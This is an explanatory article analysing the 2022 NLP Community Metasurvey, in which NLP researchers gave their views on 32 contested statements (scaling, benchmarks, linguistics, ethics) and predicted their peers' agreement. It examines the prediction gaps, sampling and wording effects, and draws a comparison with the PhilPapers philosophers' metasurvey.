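# How well NLP researchers predicted each other's opinions in the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey

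## What were NLP researchers asked to predict, and how was the error measured?

In May and June 2022, the NLP Community Metasurvey asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language, whether they agreed with 32 contested statements, most of them about their own field. Respondents also estimated how many of their peers would agree with each statement. One statement was that existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, given the computing power and data that could become available this century. On average, respondents expected 47% of their peers to agree, but 17% of those who took a side did.

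This view is called scaling maximalism. The difference of 30 percentage points measures how badly researchers misjudged each other's opinion of it, not whether the view is correct. Even if the 17% who hold it are right, respondents were still wrong about how many of their colleagues do. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), who report the survey in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, say of all their results that a majority vote cannot resolve the issues. They call a mistaken belief about what one's own community believes a "false sociological belief".

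### The field in mid-2022

NLP includes machine translation, question answering, summarization and dialogue systems, as well as more theoretical work on grammar and meaning. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs its main conferences and journals. By 2022, much of the field's discussion was about large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text by predicting the next word. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and Google's PaLM (2022) could write fluent prose and attempt many tasks that had each previously needed a purpose-built system.

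Their developers had relied heavily on scaling, which means training much the same kind of network with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more text and more computing power. Computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin. Scaling maximalism is a strong version of Sutton's position. Its opponents in NLP expect that some important problems will also require knowledge that experts build in, such as representations of sentence structure from linguistic theory.

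Researchers mostly tracked progress with benchmarks, which are standard test sets for scoring and comparing systems. They openly disagreed about whether the field had become too focused on raising those scores, and one of the 32 statements was about this.

The large models had also revived discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with broad, human-like competence. Michael and colleagues didn't define the term, because some respondents would have objected to any definition. Instead, they asked respondents to answer according to how they thought the community should use it. Two people who agreed with the same statement about AGI may therefore have meant different things by the term.

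The metasurvey closed about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so both the opinions and the predictions predate it. Quanta Magazine (2025), which interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers, reported that the rapid growth of large language models surprised many people in the field. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) describes an existential crisis among NLP researchers.

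### Why ask researchers about each other

Julian Michael, then at the University of Washington, and Samuel R. Bowman of New York University ran the survey with nine co-authors, most of them also at New York University. They took the idea from the PhilPapers Survey, in which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers put 30 questions to the faculty of 99 leading philosophy departments in late 2009. In a companion "metasurvey", Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to estimate the results, and individual estimates were off by about 15 percentage points on average.

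*What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) gives a reason to care about such estimates. In any field, authors can use some views as premises without defending them, while other views need an argument every time. Bourget and Chalmers thought the views that need no defense were more likely to be the ones most people in the field *believe* most people accept than the ones most people actually accept. They imagined a philosopher who accepts the distinction between analytic truths (true by virtue of meaning) and synthetic ones, and who thinks her article would be stronger if she relied on it. She leaves it out solely because she believes that a large majority of philosophers reject it. If a large majority in fact accept it, her mistake about her colleagues has made the article worse by her own standards.

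The first version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) applied this argument to NLP. A researcher early in her career may avoid a topic she considers important because she expects reviewers not to value it. Other researchers may put effort into defending a supposedly provocative position that most of their readers already hold. Researchers may also make the opposite mistake and build an argument on a premise that only seems settled. Such an argument fails to convince much of its audience, and over time groups with different premises may stop talking to each other.

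Michael and colleagues say researchers are prone to these mistakes because of how they learn what their colleagues think. Researchers talk to people at their own institution, listen to invited speakers and panels, and read Twitter. They tend to spend time with people like themselves, and prominent or controversial people get a disproportionate share of attention. This explanation is plausible, but it was a motive for the survey rather than one of its findings. The survey measured the mistaken beliefs but not any harm they caused.

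### From a statement to a percentage

Michael and colleagues looked for issues that NLP researchers often discussed and publicly disagreed about. They were particularly interested in opinions whose holders seemed to think either that few others agreed (a "hot take") or that most did. The 32 statements are therefore not a random sample of what NLP researchers think about, and researchers may well predict each other's opinions more accurately on less contentious topics.

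The authors drew up a long list of candidates, voted, and kept roughly the top 30. In February and March 2022 Michael tried out drafts in six pilot studies with about 26 people from computer science and linguistics departments, mostly in the United States. After each group had taken the survey he asked them, in a video call, which questions seemed leading, which they might have refused to answer and what might have made them quit halfway. The authors then revised the wording and the instructions. The final statements fell into six sections: the state of the field, scale and the use of linguistic knowledge, AGI and major risks, language understanding, promising research programs, and ethics. (One further question asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. Respondents ranked the possible answers by expected popularity, so it yields no percentages of the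 kind described here.)

Every statement takes a side. For example, respondents had to agree or disagree that the field "focuses too much on scaling up machine learning models". The authors knew that strong wording can push people toward an answer. They considered writing a negated version of each statement and showing each person one of the two at random, but decided against it because it would have complicated the analysis and because the people who attack an opinion are not always the people who would defend its negation.

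For each statement, respondents had four main choices, with no neutral midpoint: agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree and disagree. The instructions told people to pick a "weak" answer even if they leaned only slightly, so someone who thought "it depends, but probably not" would mark "weakly disagree". This forced people to take a side, which suited the authors' purpose, but it also means that a figure such as 17% agreement includes people who barely agree.

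Instead of taking a side, respondents could answer that they knew too little about the issue, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to say. On every statement, fewer than 20% of respondents chose one of these options, and on three-quarters of the statements fewer than 10% did. The percentages exclude these answers, so actual agreement is the number of people who agreed or weakly agreed, divided by the number who took a side.

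At the end of each section, after giving their own opinions on all its statements, respondents answered meta-questions about other people's answers. They predicted what percentage of community members, among those on the agree/disagree spectrum, would mark "agree" or "weakly agree". Both the predictions and the results therefore exclude opt-out answers. Respondents chose one of five ranges, each 20 points wide, from 0–20% to 80–100%. They could skip a meta-question, though the instructions encouraged a best guess.

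To turn the ranges into a single figure, the authors counted each answer as the midpoint of its range and took the average. In the following example all the numbers are invented. One hundred people predict how many of their peers will agree with some statement:

| Range chosen | Midpoint | People choosing it (invented) | Midpoint × people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 20–40% | 30 | 25 | 750 |
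| 40–60% | 50 | 35 | 1,750 |
| 60–80% | 70 | 20 | 1,400 |
| 80–100% | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Total | | 100 | 4,900 |

Dividing 4,900 by 100 gives a predicted agreement of 49%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when the same hundred people gave their own opinions, 10 opted out, 36 agreed or weakly agreed, and 54 disagreed or weakly disagreed. Actual agreement is then 36 out of 90, or 40%.

The gap is predicted agreement minus actual agreement, in percentage points. In the invented example it is 49 − 40 = +9. The gap is positive when respondents overestimated support for the statement and negative when they underestimated it. For scaling maximalism the gap is 47 − 17 = +30.

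This kind of gap describes the group's average, so it can be small even when most individuals are far off. If half the respondents chose 0–20% and the other half 80–100%, predicted agreement would be 50%. If actual agreement were also 50%, the gap would be zero, although nobody had come close. The mean absolute error measures the size of individual errors by averaging them without letting overestimates cancel underestimates. Michael and colleagues computed it for groups of respondents, sorted by confidence in their own predictions. The "completely confident", 5% of the sample, had the largest average error, at 20.9 points, and the "slightly confident" had the smallest, at 18.5 points. Michael and colleagues had considered dropping the predictions of less confident people, but after this result they kept everyone's and weighted them equally.

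The procedure differs in two ways from the philosophy survey it was modeled on. Bourget and Chalmers asked for exact percentages instead of ranges, and they collected the predictions in a separate questionnaire. In their target group, 931 philosophers completed the main survey but only 216 completed the metasurvey, a drop they attributed to the greater mental effort of the task. The NLP survey collected opinions and rough predictions in a single questionnaire of about 20 minutes. This gave up some precision but allowed predictions and opinions to be compared for largely the same people.

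### Who answered, and whom they were predicting

The NLP Community Metasurvey defined a target population so that everyone would be making predictions about the same people. It consisted of researchers who had published at least two papers in the main ACL conferences and journals in the previous three years. The survey's organizers later counted 6,323 such people in the ACL's online archive. The survey instructions gave an earlier figure of about 5,650, but the difference is unlikely to have affected anyone's guess about percentages.

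Anyone doing NLP research could take part. The authors advertised on Twitter, through the ACL's mailing list, on Slack and WeChat, and with flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. They also sent personal invitations to 568 authors with at least eight qualifying papers, and promised a $10 donation to charity for each response. In all, 480 people completed the survey. The published results cover only the 327 who reported enough recent papers to belong to the target population, about 5% of its 6,323 members. This is a large sample for the field. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, a 2026 survey of researchers, lists recent surveys of the NLP community with between 135 and 327 respondents, and the metasurvey is the largest of them.

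Of the 327 respondents, 73% worked or studied in academia and 22% in industry, and 41% were faculty members or senior managers. Respondents were more likely than ACL members to live in the United States (58% versus 35%) and less likely to live in the Asia-Pacific region (8% versus 26%). Two-thirds were men, roughly the same share as in the ACL's published attendance figures for an earlier conference.

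Michael and colleagues instructed participants to predict what percentage of the target population would agree, and repeated the definition of that population in a note under each set of meta-questions. In their introduction, though, they describe the task as predicting the percentage of *respondents* who would agree. They could not know what all 6,323 people in the population thought, so they compared the predictions with the answers of the 327 who chose to take part. If those 327 had unusual opinions, a researcher with perfect knowledge of the whole population would still have appeared wrong.

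## Which opinions did they misjudge, and which did they get right?

On average, respondents underestimated agreement with 24 of the 32 statements, overestimated it for seven, and got one right to the nearest point. The average gap, ignoring its direction, was about 12 points. The table below gives 17 of the statements, starting with the largest gaps. It leaves out the four on AGI and major risks, which respondents mostly predicted well. Michael and colleagues' text and charts differ on a few figures, such as agreement that private firms have too much influence (74% or 77%) and predicted agreement on expert-designed inductive biases (31% or 37%). The numbers here come from the charts.

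| Statement (shortened) | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% | +30 |
| NLP should do more to incorporate insights from other relevant sciences | 53% | 82% | −29 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% | −23 |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% | +22 |
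| Industry will produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years | 64% | 86% | −22 |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% | −19 |
| Linguistics or cognitive science will inspire one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 | 42% | 61% | −19 |
| NLP research has had a positive impact on the world | 73% | 89% | −16 |
| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 61% | 77% | −16 |
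| Ethical considerations can be at odds with scientific progress | 59% | 74% | −15 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% | −14 |
| Some important problems will require expert-designed inductive biases | 37% | 51% | −14 |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 38% | 50% | −12 |
| Text-only benchmarks can measure language understanding | 47% | 36% | +11 |
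| A model trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% | −2 |
| The carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern | 58% | 60% | −2 |
| Releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 57% | 59% | −2 |

### Scaling

Scaling maximalism produced the largest gap in the survey. The phrases "established existing techniques" and "any important real-world problem" in the statement help explain why so few people accepted it. A researcher who expects bigger models to solve almost everything, but thinks one important problem will need a new idea, should disagree. So should one who expects rapid progress from bigger models combined with new training methods.

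In the 2023 version of their paper, Michael and colleagues noted that more training data had brought further gains since the survey, but that the leading models also used new techniques. One example was Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI-generated feedback based on written principles. Success that relied on such techniques would not show that the 17% were right.

The strong wording was partly deliberate. In a comment on the post *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a member of the survey team said that pilot participants had often encouraged the team to use framings that people saw as controversial or debatable.

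The 83% who disagreed were therefore not all opponents of scaling, and 57% of respondents regarded recent large-scale modeling as a significant step toward AGI. Respondents predicted that 58% would agree with a milder statement, that the field currently focuses too much on scaling up models, but 72% did. A researcher who expects a lot from scaling could still agree with this statement because they think other work is neglected.

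Some people may also have agreed with this statement because private firms lead the scaling. People who agreed with it also tended to agree that private firms have too much influence. The correlation was 0.43 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), the strongest between any two statements from different sections of the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that some critics of industry's influence object to the expensive style of research that private firms lead.

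On both statements, respondents thought their colleagues were more favorable to scaling than those colleagues actually were. They correctly expected a majority to think the field was overdoing scale, but underestimated the size of that majority. Their more serious error was on scaling maximalism, the extreme view in favor of scale, where they expected a nearly even split (though individual predictions varied widely) but only about one in six agreed.

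Michael and colleagues think public discussion of models such as PaLM may not have reflected what the field as a whole believed. Their survey only weakly supports the idea that the field was split into two camps of about equal size, for and against scale. When they looked for groups of opinions that varied together, the most prominent was enthusiasm for large models, but it accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in the data.

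### Benchmarks

Michael and colleagues write in their abstract that the community greatly overestimates its own belief in "the usefulness of benchmarks". But the survey's main statement on the subject was that the field "focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks". Respondents predicted 65% agreement, and 88% agreed. The statement is about how much researchers focus on scores, and someone can agree with it and still find benchmarks useful.

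Samuel Bowman, one of the survey's organizers, had already argued for such a combination of views. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) called benchmarking in that area "broken". The best systems had approached or passed human scores on all nine language tasks in GLUE, a popular benchmark, yet experts could easily find simple cases where high-scoring systems failed. Many benchmarks could no longer show whether a new system was really better.

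They wanted better benchmarks that cover the full range of skills a task requires, have reliable correct answers, include enough examples to detect small improvements, and discourage socially biased systems. They estimated that 500,000 examples, each labeled by ten people, would cost more than $1 million, and thought the field should weigh such costs against the time and computing power it wastes when it can't measure progress. Someone with these views could agree that the field chases benchmark scores too much and still consider benchmarks essential.

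Another statement, closer to the question of usefulness, was that researchers can, in principle, evaluate how well a model understands language by tracking its performance on text-only benchmarks. Respondents predicted that 47% would agree, and 36% did. They overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks by 11 points, but only for text-only benchmarks used to measure language understanding. Someone could disagree with the statement because they think a test of understanding needs images or physical action, and still be happy to use text benchmarks to compare translation systems.

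Respondents predicted that 49% of their colleagues would say a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and that 47% would say text-only tests could measure this understanding. The actual figures were 51% and 36%, so respondents also seem to have missed a distinction that their colleagues made. Some researchers apparently believe that a model can learn things from text that a text-only test can't detect.

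A later survey on a related subject also found doubts about testing. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers from NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. Of these, 62% said that no existing test adequately measures intelligence, and 37% supported the most popular kind of test, which checks how well a system generalizes to new situations.

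### Linguistics, other sciences and new problems

Respondents underestimated support for several alternatives to scaling. Half of those who took a side agreed that some important problems will require explicit representations of language structure that draw on linguistic theory, such as diagrams of a sentence's syntax. Respondents had predicted 38%. Similarly, 51% agreed that some problems will require strong inductive biases designed by experts, meaning assumptions built into a system that steer what it learns from data. Respondents had predicted 37%.

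Someone can reject scaling maximalism without holding either of these views. Since 83% of respondents rejected it and only 50% thought linguistic structure was necessary, at least about a third must have thought that existing techniques won't be enough but that explicit linguistic structure isn't required. They may have expected new learning methods to solve the remaining problems.

Women were more likely than men to think linguistic structure is necessary (65% versus 42%), and the predicted figure of 38% was much closer to the men's. Women also agreed more often with the statement about inductive biases (62% versus 49%), though that difference was not statistically significant.

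In the most surprising result in this group, 61% of respondents agreed that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would probably take clear inspiration from specific, non-trivial results of the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. Respondents had expected only 42% of their peers to agree. Michael and colleagues were also surprised, because even the most-cited systems of the time didn't seem to meet this standard. Those systems owed little to cognitive science beyond rough versions of ideas such as neurons and attention, which are much older than 50 years. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, written by a member of the team, calls the majority's view "very optimistic". Respondents who predicted low agreement may have had a sound view of the technology and assumed that their colleagues shared it.

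The largest underestimate was of support for interdisciplinary work. Of those who took a side, 82% agreed that NLP researchers should give greater priority to insights and methods from fields such as sociolinguistics, cognitive science and human-computer interaction. The average prediction was 53%. Only 11% of predictors chose the correct range, 80–100%, but those who chose 60–80% were not far off. Agreement was higher among academics (85%) than among people in industry (68%), but even the industry figure was well above the prediction.

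Michael and colleagues suggest that the answers in favor of interdisciplinary work may be a form of "wishful thinking". Many respondents doubted that scaling would be enough and hoped that other sciences would supply what was missing, but perhaps few knew how to get useful results that way. Researchers would then publish little interdisciplinary work despite wanting more of it, and anyone who judged their colleagues' interests by their papers would underestimate the demand. This explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. The statement was also easy to agree with, because respondents didn't have to say what should receive less priority.

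Respondents also misjudged where their peers thought the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The choices were hardware and data scaling, better machine learning algorithms, data collection and labeling, "problem formulation and task design" (working out which problems systems should solve and how to define them), or something else. Problem formulation was the most popular answer, with 33%, but respondents had expected it to be scaling. When they ranked the answers by expected popularity, only 12% put problem formulation first, and on average it came third.

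A fifth of those who ranked the answers put "other" first, though very few people had chosen it as their own answer. Michael and colleagues assumed that these people had ranked the options backwards, so they reversed those rankings. The overall trends were much the same without this correction.

### The field's value and its ethics

Respondents underestimated how critical their colleagues were of the field's research. 67% agreed that most published NLP research is of "dubious scientific value", but respondents had expected slightly less than half to agree. The phrase could mean that most papers are unsound, or only that most findings are unimportant or don't hold up well, which may be true of many sciences. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics of the field's standards may not often speak up in public, or that other researchers may see those who do as unrepresentative.

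But respondents also underestimated how favorable their colleagues were toward the field. They predicted that 73% would agree that NLP research has had a positive impact on the world, and 89% did. For its future impact, the figures were 71% and 87%. The authors suggest that this gap may arise because pessimists are too prominent in public discussion. Each explanation is reasonable, but the two point in opposite directions, and the survey has no separate evidence for either. In all three cases a large majority agreed, but respondents predicted a smaller majority or none, which might only reflect a tendency for average predictions to fall near the middle.

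Opinion about industry was also more one-sided than respondents predicted. They predicted that 64% would expect industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next decade, but 86% did. They predicted that 61% would think private firms had too much influence, but 77% did. Many respondents evidently held both views, expecting industry's papers to be the most cited without thinking this was good for the field.

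On ethics, respondents were most wrong about how many would agree that better data and more accurate models could, in principle, solve the main ethical challenges of current machine learning systems. They predicted 47%, but only 25% agreed. Better data might help a speech recognizer that makes more mistakes with some accents, but it wouldn't help if the objection to a surveillance system is that it works too well. Most respondents apparently thought the main challenges included some of this second kind.

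Respondents also underestimated agreement that ethical considerations can sometimes be at odds with the progress of science (59% predicted, 74% actual). Several people commented that ethically harmful "progress" shouldn't count as progress at all, or was bound to be pseudoscience. Nobody commented that ethical problems were easy to solve or less important than scientific progress, so the remaining 26% shouldn't be read as indifferent to ethics.

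### Accurate averages and inaccurate individuals

On some disputed questions, the average prediction was within two percentage points of the actual result. Respondents predicted that 49% would agree that a model trained only on text could understand language, and 51% did. They predicted 38% agreement that most recent research on model architectures was "on the wrong track", and 37% agreed. They were similarly accurate on whether carbon footprint should be a major concern and whether it is unethical to release an easily misused system.

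Michael and colleagues call language understanding a "known controversy" and conclude that anyone writing for a broad NLP audience shouldn't take either side for granted. That advice seems sound for 2022. However, an even split is the easiest result to predict by accident, since people who have no idea may choose the middle range.

Opinions also differed widely between groups. In the United States, 61% of respondents thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Among women, 78% thought NLP researchers should treat the carbon footprint of training large models as a major concern, compared with 51% of men. A researcher who knew only the overall figure could still badly misjudge opinion at a particular conference or department.

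Opinion on language understanding may have changed since 2022. Højer and colleagues saw a shift from that year's even split in their later survey, where only about a third of respondents said that current systems lacked understanding. The comparison is weak because the later survey covered more fields and asked about existing systems instead of possible ones. Respondents also picked missing abilities from a list, and may have left one unticked without believing that systems had it. For instance, 47% didn't tick embodiment (a place in the physical world), which systems such as ChatGPT clearly lack.

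On average, respondents predicted that 35% would agree that governments should regulate NLP systems, close to the actual 41%. But many individual guesses were too low, with 31% of respondents choosing the lowest range, 0–20%.

In every confidence group that Michael and colleagues compared, individual predictions were off by at least 18.5 points on average. That is slightly worse than ticking 40–60% for every statement, which would have given an average error of about 17 points. Someone who chose the correct range for all 32 statements would still have been off by about 5 points on average, because the midpoint of a range is rarely the exact answer.

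More confident respondents did not make more accurate predictions. The "completely confident" did worst, even though they skipped 11% of the predictions, compared with 5% for the "slightly confident". The difference in accuracy between these two groups was the only statistically significant one involving the "completely confident". That group had only about 15 people, too few to show that confident researchers are generally worse at predicting their colleagues' opinions.

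## Are the gaps real mistakes about peers, or products of the survey?

A gap between predicted and actual agreement can come from researchers' mistaken beliefs about each other, but also from uncertainty or from a sample that differs from the community they had in mind. Sampling error is too small to matter much. If the 327 respondents had been a random sample, the 17% figure for scaling maximalism would have a margin of error of about 4 points, and the gap was 30 points.

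### Averages drawn toward 50%

Michael and colleagues noticed that respondents rarely expected an issue to be less controversial than it was. They named only two clear exceptions, the statements that linguistic structure and expert-designed inductive biases are necessary. Their figures contain a third, the statement that most recent research on explainable models (systems built so that people can follow how they reach an answer) was on the wrong track. Respondents predicted 36% agreement, but 50% agreed. On most other statements, respondents expected a more even split than there was. Michael and colleagues suggest that social media may amplify controversy, or that the predictions may have moved toward 50% because respondents were uncertain.

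Uncertainty has this effect because mistakes at the end of a scale can go in only one direction. Someone who should choose 0–20% can only err upward. Suppose half of a group correctly choose 0–20% and the other half guess at random among the five ranges. The first half average 10% and the second half 50%, so the group's prediction is 30%, even though nobody in it has any reason to think the view is popular. People who have no idea may also choose 40–60%, which would raise the average by the same amount.

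In this example, the prediction on scaling maximalism would reach 47% only if more than nine in ten respondents guessed at random. About six in ten would be enough to produce the prediction on the statement that the field focuses too much on benchmarks.

Using midpoints also meant that no average prediction could fall below 10% or rise above 90%. Actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%, so this limit did not rule out an accurate average for any statement. Predicted agreement with scaling maximalism was too high, but if everyone had chosen the correct range, it would have been 10%, which is too low.

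The 32 published pairs of figures show how strong the overall pull was. (Michael and colleagues did not publish the calculations that follow, which use only the rounded numbers in their charts.) Actual agreement averaged 57.4% and predicted agreement 50.5%. The prediction was closer to 50% than the truth was on 23 statements, further away on seven, and equally far on two. The straight line that best fits the pairs is:

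predicted agreement ≈ 25.3 + 0.44 × actual agreement

The line rises by less than half a point for each point of actual agreement. If respondents had predicted perfectly, it would rise by one point. The table compares the line with respondents' predictions on ten statements.

| Statement (shortened) | Actual agreement | Prediction on the line | Prediction by respondents | Difference from the line |
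|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 36% | 47% | +11 |
| NLP research has had a positive impact | 89% | 64% | 73% | +9 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 64% | 65% | +1 |
| Industry will produce the most-cited papers | 86% | 63% | 64% | +1 |
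| Most published NLP research is of dubious value | 67% | 55% | 48% | −7 |
| NLP should do more to incorporate other sciences | 82% | 61% | 53% | −8 |
| Linguistics or cognitive science will inspire a top system | 61% | 52% | 42% | −10 |
| Expert-designed inductive biases will be necessary | 51% | 48% | 37% | −11 |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 47% | 36% | −11 |

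The benchmark gap is one of the largest in the survey, but it is almost exactly what the line gives for a statement with 88% agreement, so it needs no explanation specific to benchmarks. Scaling maximalism is further from the line than any other statement. 17% of respondents agreed with it, and general compression alone would raise the prediction to about 33%. That accounts for roughly half of the 30-point gap and leaves 14 points to explain.

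The statements about linguistics, inductive biases and other sciences differ from the line in the opposite direction. So even after allowing for compression toward 50%, respondents overestimated their colleagues' support for scaling and underestimated their support for the alternatives. Compression also can't move an average past 50%, yet respondents predicted that only minorities would agree with the statements about dubious research and inspiration from linguistics, when clear majorities did.

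Scaling maximalism is one of the statements the line was fitted to, and it helps raise the line's lower end. Refitting the line to the other 31 statements lowers the figure for scaling maximalism from 33% to 30%, so compression then accounts for slightly less than half of the gap. More importantly, a prediction on the line may still be a real mistake. If public debate made every issue look more contested than it was, predictions would shrink toward 50% in the same way, and respondents would be wrong about their colleagues. The line shows which gaps are unusually large for their level of agreement, but not why the usual gap is as large as it is.

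### The people who answered

Most respondents were academics, and Michael and colleagues concede that people may have pictured a larger share of industry researchers when making their predictions. They mention this as a possible reason for the gaps on private firms' influence and on scaling. They didn't ask respondents what mix of people they had in mind, but a different mix could explain a gap only to the extent that academics and industry researchers answered differently.

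Among academics, 82% agreed that private firms have too much influence, compared with 58% of people in industry. Respondents predicted that 61% overall would agree. If everyone in the field worked in one of these two sectors, that prediction would be right if about 88% worked in industry. Moderately overestimating industry's share could therefore explain part of this gap but not all of it. It can't explain the gap on interdisciplinary work, where agreement was well above the prediction even among people in industry.

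The paper does not break down responses on scaling maximalism by sector, but an extreme case gives a bound. If all of the 17% who agreed worked in industry, which supplied 22% of respondents, then about 77% of industry respondents agreed (17 ÷ 22) and nobody else did. Industry would then have to make up about 61% of the field (47 ÷ 77) for overall agreement to reach 47%. This assumes that respondents represent their own sectors and ignores small differences in how many opted out.

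The explanation is less plausible if the split between sectors was less extreme. If fewer than 47% of industry respondents agreed, no mix of sectors could produce 47% overall. For industry to reach 47%, agreement elsewhere would have to be only about 8 or 9%, a difference of more than 38 points. A difference that large should have been obvious in the survey's demographic correlations. The strongest correlation between any demographic group and any statement was 0.25 in absolute value, and it came from a 24-point difference on private firms' influence. The correlation between working in industry and opinion of scaling maximalism isn't among the ten strongest.

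Uneven geographic sampling can't explain the gap by itself either. Even if every ACL member in the underrepresented Asia-Pacific region (26% of members) agreed with the scaling claim, and members elsewhere agreed at the same rate as the respondents, overall agreement would reach only about 40%.

These bounds rest on the assumption that respondents are typical of their sector or region. People who choose to answer a survey of controversial opinions may differ from others in the same sector or region in ways that nobody measured. More than three-quarters of respondents used Twitter to follow NLP. Students were 35% of respondents and 53% of ACL members, according to Michael and colleagues, though they may be a smaller share of the target population, which is limited to people who have already published two papers.

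An unrepresentative sample can also make a prediction look better than it was. This may have happened on the question of whether a text-only model could understand language, where the prediction of 49% was only 2 points off. Agreement was much higher in the United States (61%) than in Europe (31%), and Americans were overrepresented. If Americans and Europeans were weighted in proportion to ACL membership, and everyone else's agreement lay between those two figures, the overall result would be between about 42% and 52%. The prediction would still be reasonable, but it might be off by as much as 7 points.

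Michael and colleagues chose not to reweight their results in this way, for good reasons. They had no reliable figures for the makeup of the target population, only stand-ins such as ACL membership. They also had too few respondents from some groups. For example, only about 26 came from the Asia-Pacific region, and each would have had to count more than three times. If those few weren't typical of their region, giving them more weight would have replaced a known bias with one that is harder to detect.

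### Whether the wording affected both answers equally

Words such as "plausible" and "major concern" are vague, and some respondents may have answered to show which camp they belonged to. Michael and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that they should affect opinions and predictions equally, so comparing the two is still meaningful. This defense is fair if respondents read a statement the same way when giving their own opinion and when predicting others', and expect their colleagues to read it that way too.

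There is some evidence against that condition. In the metasurvey of philosophers that inspired this one, participants greatly underestimated how many colleagues would choose an "other" answer instead of one of the main positions. Bourget and Chalmers thought this might reflect mistakes about "others' survey-answering psychology" more than mistakes about philosophy. They removed the "other" answers before comparing predictions with results, as the NLP survey did with opt-outs. But people who misjudge how often their colleagues will reject a question may also misjudge how they will react to a strongly worded one.

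The NLP predictions were also too low overall. Actual agreement averaged 57%. If respondents had only shrunk their predictions toward 50%, at the rate of the fitted line, those predictions would have averaged about 53%, but they averaged 50.5%. One possible reason is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey statement asserts. It would raise actual agreement, but it would raise predicted agreement only if respondents allowed for it in others. The survey can't show whether this happened because it didn't include negated versions of the statements.

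The wording matters most for scaling maximalism. That statement covers "any" important problem, while the statements about linguistic structure and inductive biases concern only "some", so a careful reader has good reason to reject the first and can accept the other two quite easily. Someone predicting other people's answers might pay less attention to these words and instead estimate how many colleagues belong to a pro-scaling or pro-linguistics camp. The predictions of 47%, 38% and 37% look like estimates of that kind.

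Michael and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people replaced a hard question with an easier one before answering. They don't suggest that this happened more often with predictions, but if it did, their defense would fail on the statements where predictions were furthest from the line. The milder statement that the field focuses too much on scale is consistent with this, since respondents predicted 58% and the line gives 57%.

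Even so, 47% may have been too high an estimate of the pro-scaling camp. Only 28% of those who took a side disagreed that the field focuses too much on scale. But 57% saw recent large-scale modeling as a significant step toward AGI, so the size of the camp depends on how one defines it. Wording is a weaker explanation for the gap on interdisciplinary work, where the statement was only about "greater priority" and respondents' prediction was still 8 points below the line.

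### The same test on philosophers

The metasurvey by PhilPapers, an online philosophy archive, avoided several of the NLP survey's weaknesses. Participants typed in exact percentages, so their predictions didn't have to be estimated from the midpoints of ranges. The questionnaire also described the population they were predicting: about 2,000 faculty members in 100 leading departments, 63 of them in the United States and 18 in the United Kingdom. Bourget and Chalmers report in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that 47% of this group completed the main survey, compared with about 5% of the target group for the NLP survey.

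In all, 727 people made predictions, including 216 from the target group. The organizers decided against a prize for the most accurate prediction because they didn't want to push people to guess when they had no idea. Individual errors in the target group were smaller on average than in the NLP survey, partly because the NLP survey used 20-point ranges.

On the 21 questions with two main answers, the philosophers' average prediction missed the result by about 10 points, compared with 12 for the NLP researchers on their survey's statements. Philosophers expected an even split on whether there is a distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, but 71% of those who chose a side accepted the distinction. They also expected an even split on whether laws of nature are more than regularities in what happens, but 70% thought they were. They underestimated support for scientific realism, roughly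 the view that successful scientific theories describe the world as it is, by almost 20 points.

Predictions were compressed toward 50% here too. On 16 of the 30 questions, Bourget and Chalmers found that participants correctly expected a majority but underestimated its size. On three more, participants expected a close result when a large majority held one view. Seven positions each had support from more than three-quarters of those who chose among the main answers, and participants underestimated that support in every case, by 5 to 20 points. Across the two-answer questions, predictions were a little over half as far from 50% as the results were, compared with about two-fifths as far in the NLP survey. So the pull toward 50% doesn't depend on midpoints or on a small, self-selected sample, though either may have made it stronger in the NLP survey.

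Uncertainty can't account for the philosophers' largest mistake. They predicted that 68% would consider aesthetic value subjective, but only about 46% did, so their prediction was on the wrong side of 50% and further from it than the actual figure. They also picked the wrong leading view on three other questions. These mistakes are some of the clearest signs that an academic community can believe something false about itself, though they don't show that NLP researchers did so about scaling.

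### What kind of mistake it might be

Michael and colleagues suspect that public debate distorted researchers' picture of opinion on the ACL's anonymity rules, which restricted how authors could share papers under review, as well as on scaling. They point to heated arguments on Twitter, which may have made opponents of the rules seem more numerous than they were. Respondents expected 51% to support such restrictions, and 63% did. The explanation may be right, but the fitted line gives a prediction of 53% for this statement, so the gap is about the usual size and is little evidence of an effect from Twitter in particular.

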